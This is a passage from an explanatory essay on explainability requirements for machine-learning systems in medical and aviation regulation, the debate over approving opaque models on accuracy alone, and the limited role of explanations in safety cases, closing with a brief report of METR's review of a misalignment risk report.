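The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates diagnostic software as a medical device, published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* with the Canadian and British regulators in 2024. These principles recommend telling users about a device's purpose, development, performance, known limitations and, when available, its logic. Since the logic is only needed when available, a manufacturer can follow the principles without explaining individual outputs. They also recommend designing the information for the people who need it, but don't specify how well those people must understand it.

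US law gives explanations a bigger role in deciding which software the FDA regulates at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some programs that advise doctors do not count as medical devices if a doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. This exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. The idea is that a doctor who can check the advice will not rely on it too heavily. Experiments give some reason to doubt this, because people often don't check explanations even when they can.

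Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret their output and use it appropriately. Each system's instructions must describe its accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, any features that help to explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly and override it. It also mentions the danger of relying on the output automatically.

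Article 86 concerns people affected by a decision. If a bank refuses a loan because of a high-risk system's output, the applicant can ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025) notes that EU and UK data protection law also gives people a right to an explanation of significant automated decisions.

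It is unclear how much an applicant would learn from an explanation under Article 86. A list of Shapley values might well be clear, and a court might find it meaningful, even though two banks with different formulas can give an applicant identical lists. The article does not expressly require an explanation to show what would change the decision.

The act, as passed in 2024, applies these articles from 2 August 2026 to uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and applies the rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027. The European Commission's proposed amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, would delay the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14, to as late as December 2027 for the first group and August 2028 for regulated products. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026) shows that member states were still negotiating the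 text in March 2026. The proposed delay does not name Article 86, but that article covers only systems the act classifies as high-risk.

The EU AI Act leaves the detailed requirements for aircraft to aviation law. EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to the part of the act that contains Articles 13 and 14.

| Document | Must an explanation be available? | Must it be faithful? | Must tests show that it helps users? |
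|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, 2024 (guidance) | Yes | Yes, under "validity" | It should be understandable and relevant, with no pass mark |
| EASA proposal, 2025 (not yet in force) | Yes, to suit the context | EASA's summary names no test | EASA's summary asks for a workable human role |
| SAE and EUROCAE standard (in development) | Mainly concerns development | Mainly concerns development | Human factors left to a separate report |
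| FAA roadmap, 2024 (plan) | No | No | No |
| FDA transparency principles, 2024 (guidance) | When available | No specific test | Recommends user-centred design |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Where applicable | Not expressly | Users must be able to interpret the output |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Not as such | Not expressly | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, on request | Not expressly | Must be "clear and meaningful" |

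None of these documents sets a minimum score on a test of whether users can predict what the system will do or reject its errors. A manufacturer could still run such a test, since the methods exist and an experiment with 100 pilots or doctors costs little compared with developing an aircraft or a medical device.

### Whether accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London defends approving a model on its results in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they prescribe lithium without being sure why it steadies people's moods, because they have evidence that the drugs help. If an opaque model diagnoses patients more accurately than an interpretable one, London argues, insisting on the interpretable one could harm patients for the sake of an explanation they may not need.

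The comparison with drugs is weak in one respect, because a tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, while a model's input depends on the scanner, its settings and whether staff print words on X-rays. A model can therefore do well where it was trained and badly elsewhere. London reasonably replies that regulators should approve a model only for the tasks and conditions in which it has been tested. A trial at a second hospital can show, without a heat map, that a model depends on the word "portable", or at least that something is wrong.

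An average error rate can hide failures in a small group. A model that is wrong in 1% of cases overall could be wrong half the time for a group that makes up 2% of patients. To show that the error rate within that group is below 1%, testers need to test the model on 299 of its members without finding an error, and a random sample would have to include about 15,000 patients to contain that many. Testers also have to know that the group exists, and an explanation can sometimes suggest where to look.

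Even so, opponents of opaque models can't simply ask for explanations. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current methods cannot reassure a doctor about an individual patient. A heat map may highlight part of a lung, but the doctor still has to guess what the model found there, and tends to assume it found what a doctor would. The paper recommends thorough testing on different groups of patients instead. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) adds that a post-hoc explanation comes from a second model fitted to the first, so it offers only "ersatz understanding". It recommends that regulators focus on whether devices are safe and effective, with clinical trials where necessary.

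Rudin would answer that this is a reason to use a readable model, and Babic and colleagues' objection does not apply to a model that doctors can read directly. But where no readable model performs as well as an opaque one, as in interpreting X-rays, regulators have to choose between the opaque model and the people or older systems it would replace.

Supporters of explanations also reply that reassuring doctors is only one use for them. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help developers find faults and audit a system. *Explainable AI* (2026) compares this to inspecting a bridge, where the inspector wants to know why it stands as well as that it has stood so far. Such inspection is worthwhile because testing cannot show that a model is anywhere near perfect. If it could, the paper's own objection would hold, and nobody would need to understand a model that never fails. But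 the comparison makes heat maps seem more reliable than they are. A heat map can look sound even when the model's settings have been scrambled, so it is weaker evidence than a photograph of a crack in a bridge.

### A limited place in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer breaks the main claim into smaller ones and supports each with tests, analysis or proofs. A reviewer can then see which evidence supports each claim, and which claims would lose support if a piece of evidence turned out to be wrong.

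*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) builds a safety argument for a model that helps doctors decide when to take patients off a ventilator. It uses explanation methods to produce some of the evidence and concludes that these methods are valuable but cannot establish safety by themselves.

Critics could object that even this limited use invites wishful thinking. Doctors who find a list of the model's most important inputs medically sensible have learned only that it matches their expectations, and another method might have given a different list. The best defence is to give a sensible explanation little weight in the safety case, because it means only that the developers found no fault using one method. If an explanation points to something absurd and an experiment confirms it, however, they have found a real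 fault.

For the landing system, the claim that the aircraft will not descend short of the runway should rest mainly on the monitor and the autopilot that takes over. Test flights and data checks would support the claim that the camera model works often enough to be useful. Explanations such as heat maps would help developers find images the model handles poorly, but the argument that the aircraft is safe should hold without them.

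No such monitor exists for everything a general-purpose AI model might do, so arguments about its safety must rest on other evidence. In October 2026, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".
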